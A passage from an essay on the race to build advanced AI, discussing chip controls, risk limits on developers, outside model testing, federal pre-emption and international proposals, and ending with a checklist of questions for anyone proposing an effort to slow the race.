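Amodei's plan contained both kinds of move. He wanted to slow down without letting China overtake the United States, and he supported chip restrictions and stronger protection against the theft of models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had political reasons to say so, but even a Chinese official who wanted to cooperate would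 have had trouble explaining why the offer came with chip restrictions.

Those who impose a restriction can make it look less hostile by accepting a similar limit themselves and stating what would lead them to lift it, but they may have to give up measures that work. Amodei would probably answer that without chip controls the United States would have no lead to use for safety. Even a purely defensive move may fail to reassure a government that expects the worst, and an aggressive government may take advantage of it.

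People who warn about AI can describe the danger without promising dominance to the winner, so that their warnings don't justify racing. "Pacing the Frontier", for example, warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, but did not say what a country would gain by building it first.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He complained that it opened with a "dramatically better future" and that its mention of "security measures" made superintelligence sound like a problem ordinary methods could solve. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness had allowed people with different views to sign. Cautious wording can therefore win support but make the danger less clear.

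Officials who believe that the first superintelligence could bring dominance should not hide that belief, but they can also say that it would bring dominance only to a developer that kept control of it. Bessent's statement that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI lacks this condition. Officials can also propose sharing the benefits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are willing to pause to avoid a less severe catastrophe if winning brings less of an advantage over the loser.

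### Limits on risk and rules for everyone

A fixed limit on risk can stop a developer from cancelling a safety gain by speeding up, but only if the limit is low enough. In the earlier example, research cut a developer's risk at speed 5 from 10% to 5%. A limit of 10% would let the developer speed up until the whole gain was gone. A limit of 6% would let it go up to speed 6, which would preserve four of the five percentage points of risk reduction. The limit therefore has to become stricter as safety becomes easier to achieve.

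A strict limit would delay some useful products that would have proved safe. It is also hard to tell when a developer has reached the limit. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If experts with unusually good access can disagree about this, a developer under pressure can choose the interpretation that lets it continue. The developer can also change the limit, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February. An outside body should therefore set the limit and judge the evidence.

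Rules that bind all competitors keep customers from avoiding a safeguard by switching to another seller. According to The Decoder, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that qualified outsiders test every leading model for the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his plan, a government agency could block or withdraw models that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

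The main drawback is delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Governments can act faster with existing powers. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But intervening against one company at a time can help that company's competitors.

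A weak common rule can also replace stronger local ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz thought a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei publicly opposed broad federal pre-emption of this kind. Companies may also resist binding rules while calling for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

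Rules that only restrict releases leave another gap, because companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research. If developers withheld new abilities from the public, as Musk suggested, the race could continue in private, where customers and outside researchers would see less of it. A rule meant to slow the race also has to cover training and internal use.

No national law binds every developer in the world. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals for an international agency, or for a single international project to do all advanced AI research. These proposals face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans to put atomic energy under international control. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if the larger proposals fail.

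### Questions for a proposed effort

Funders and critics can put these questions to anyone who proposes a new effort to stop the race. Those proposing it should write down their answers before they start.

1. If nobody else joins, will the effort still do some good, or will it only weaken the people who take part?
2. What would a developer that cared only about speed gain from it?
3. How would the rival most affected by it describe it to its own government or investors? Someone who knows that rival should answer this.
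4. Who outside the effort can tell whether the participants are keeping their promises, and how long could a breach stay hidden?
5. Do its authors gain money, influence or a better position in the race if others accept their argument? Would they support the same plan if a competitor gained instead?
6. Which parts can they undo if a rival responds badly?
7. What result, by what date, would make them stop, and who will decide whether it has happened?

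The last question is the easiest to put off. The founders of a careful AI company, for example, could promise to stop training larger models if, after three years, no rival had followed their example and lengthened its testing. They should name an outside judge at the start, because by then they will have shares, salaries and colleagues to protect.
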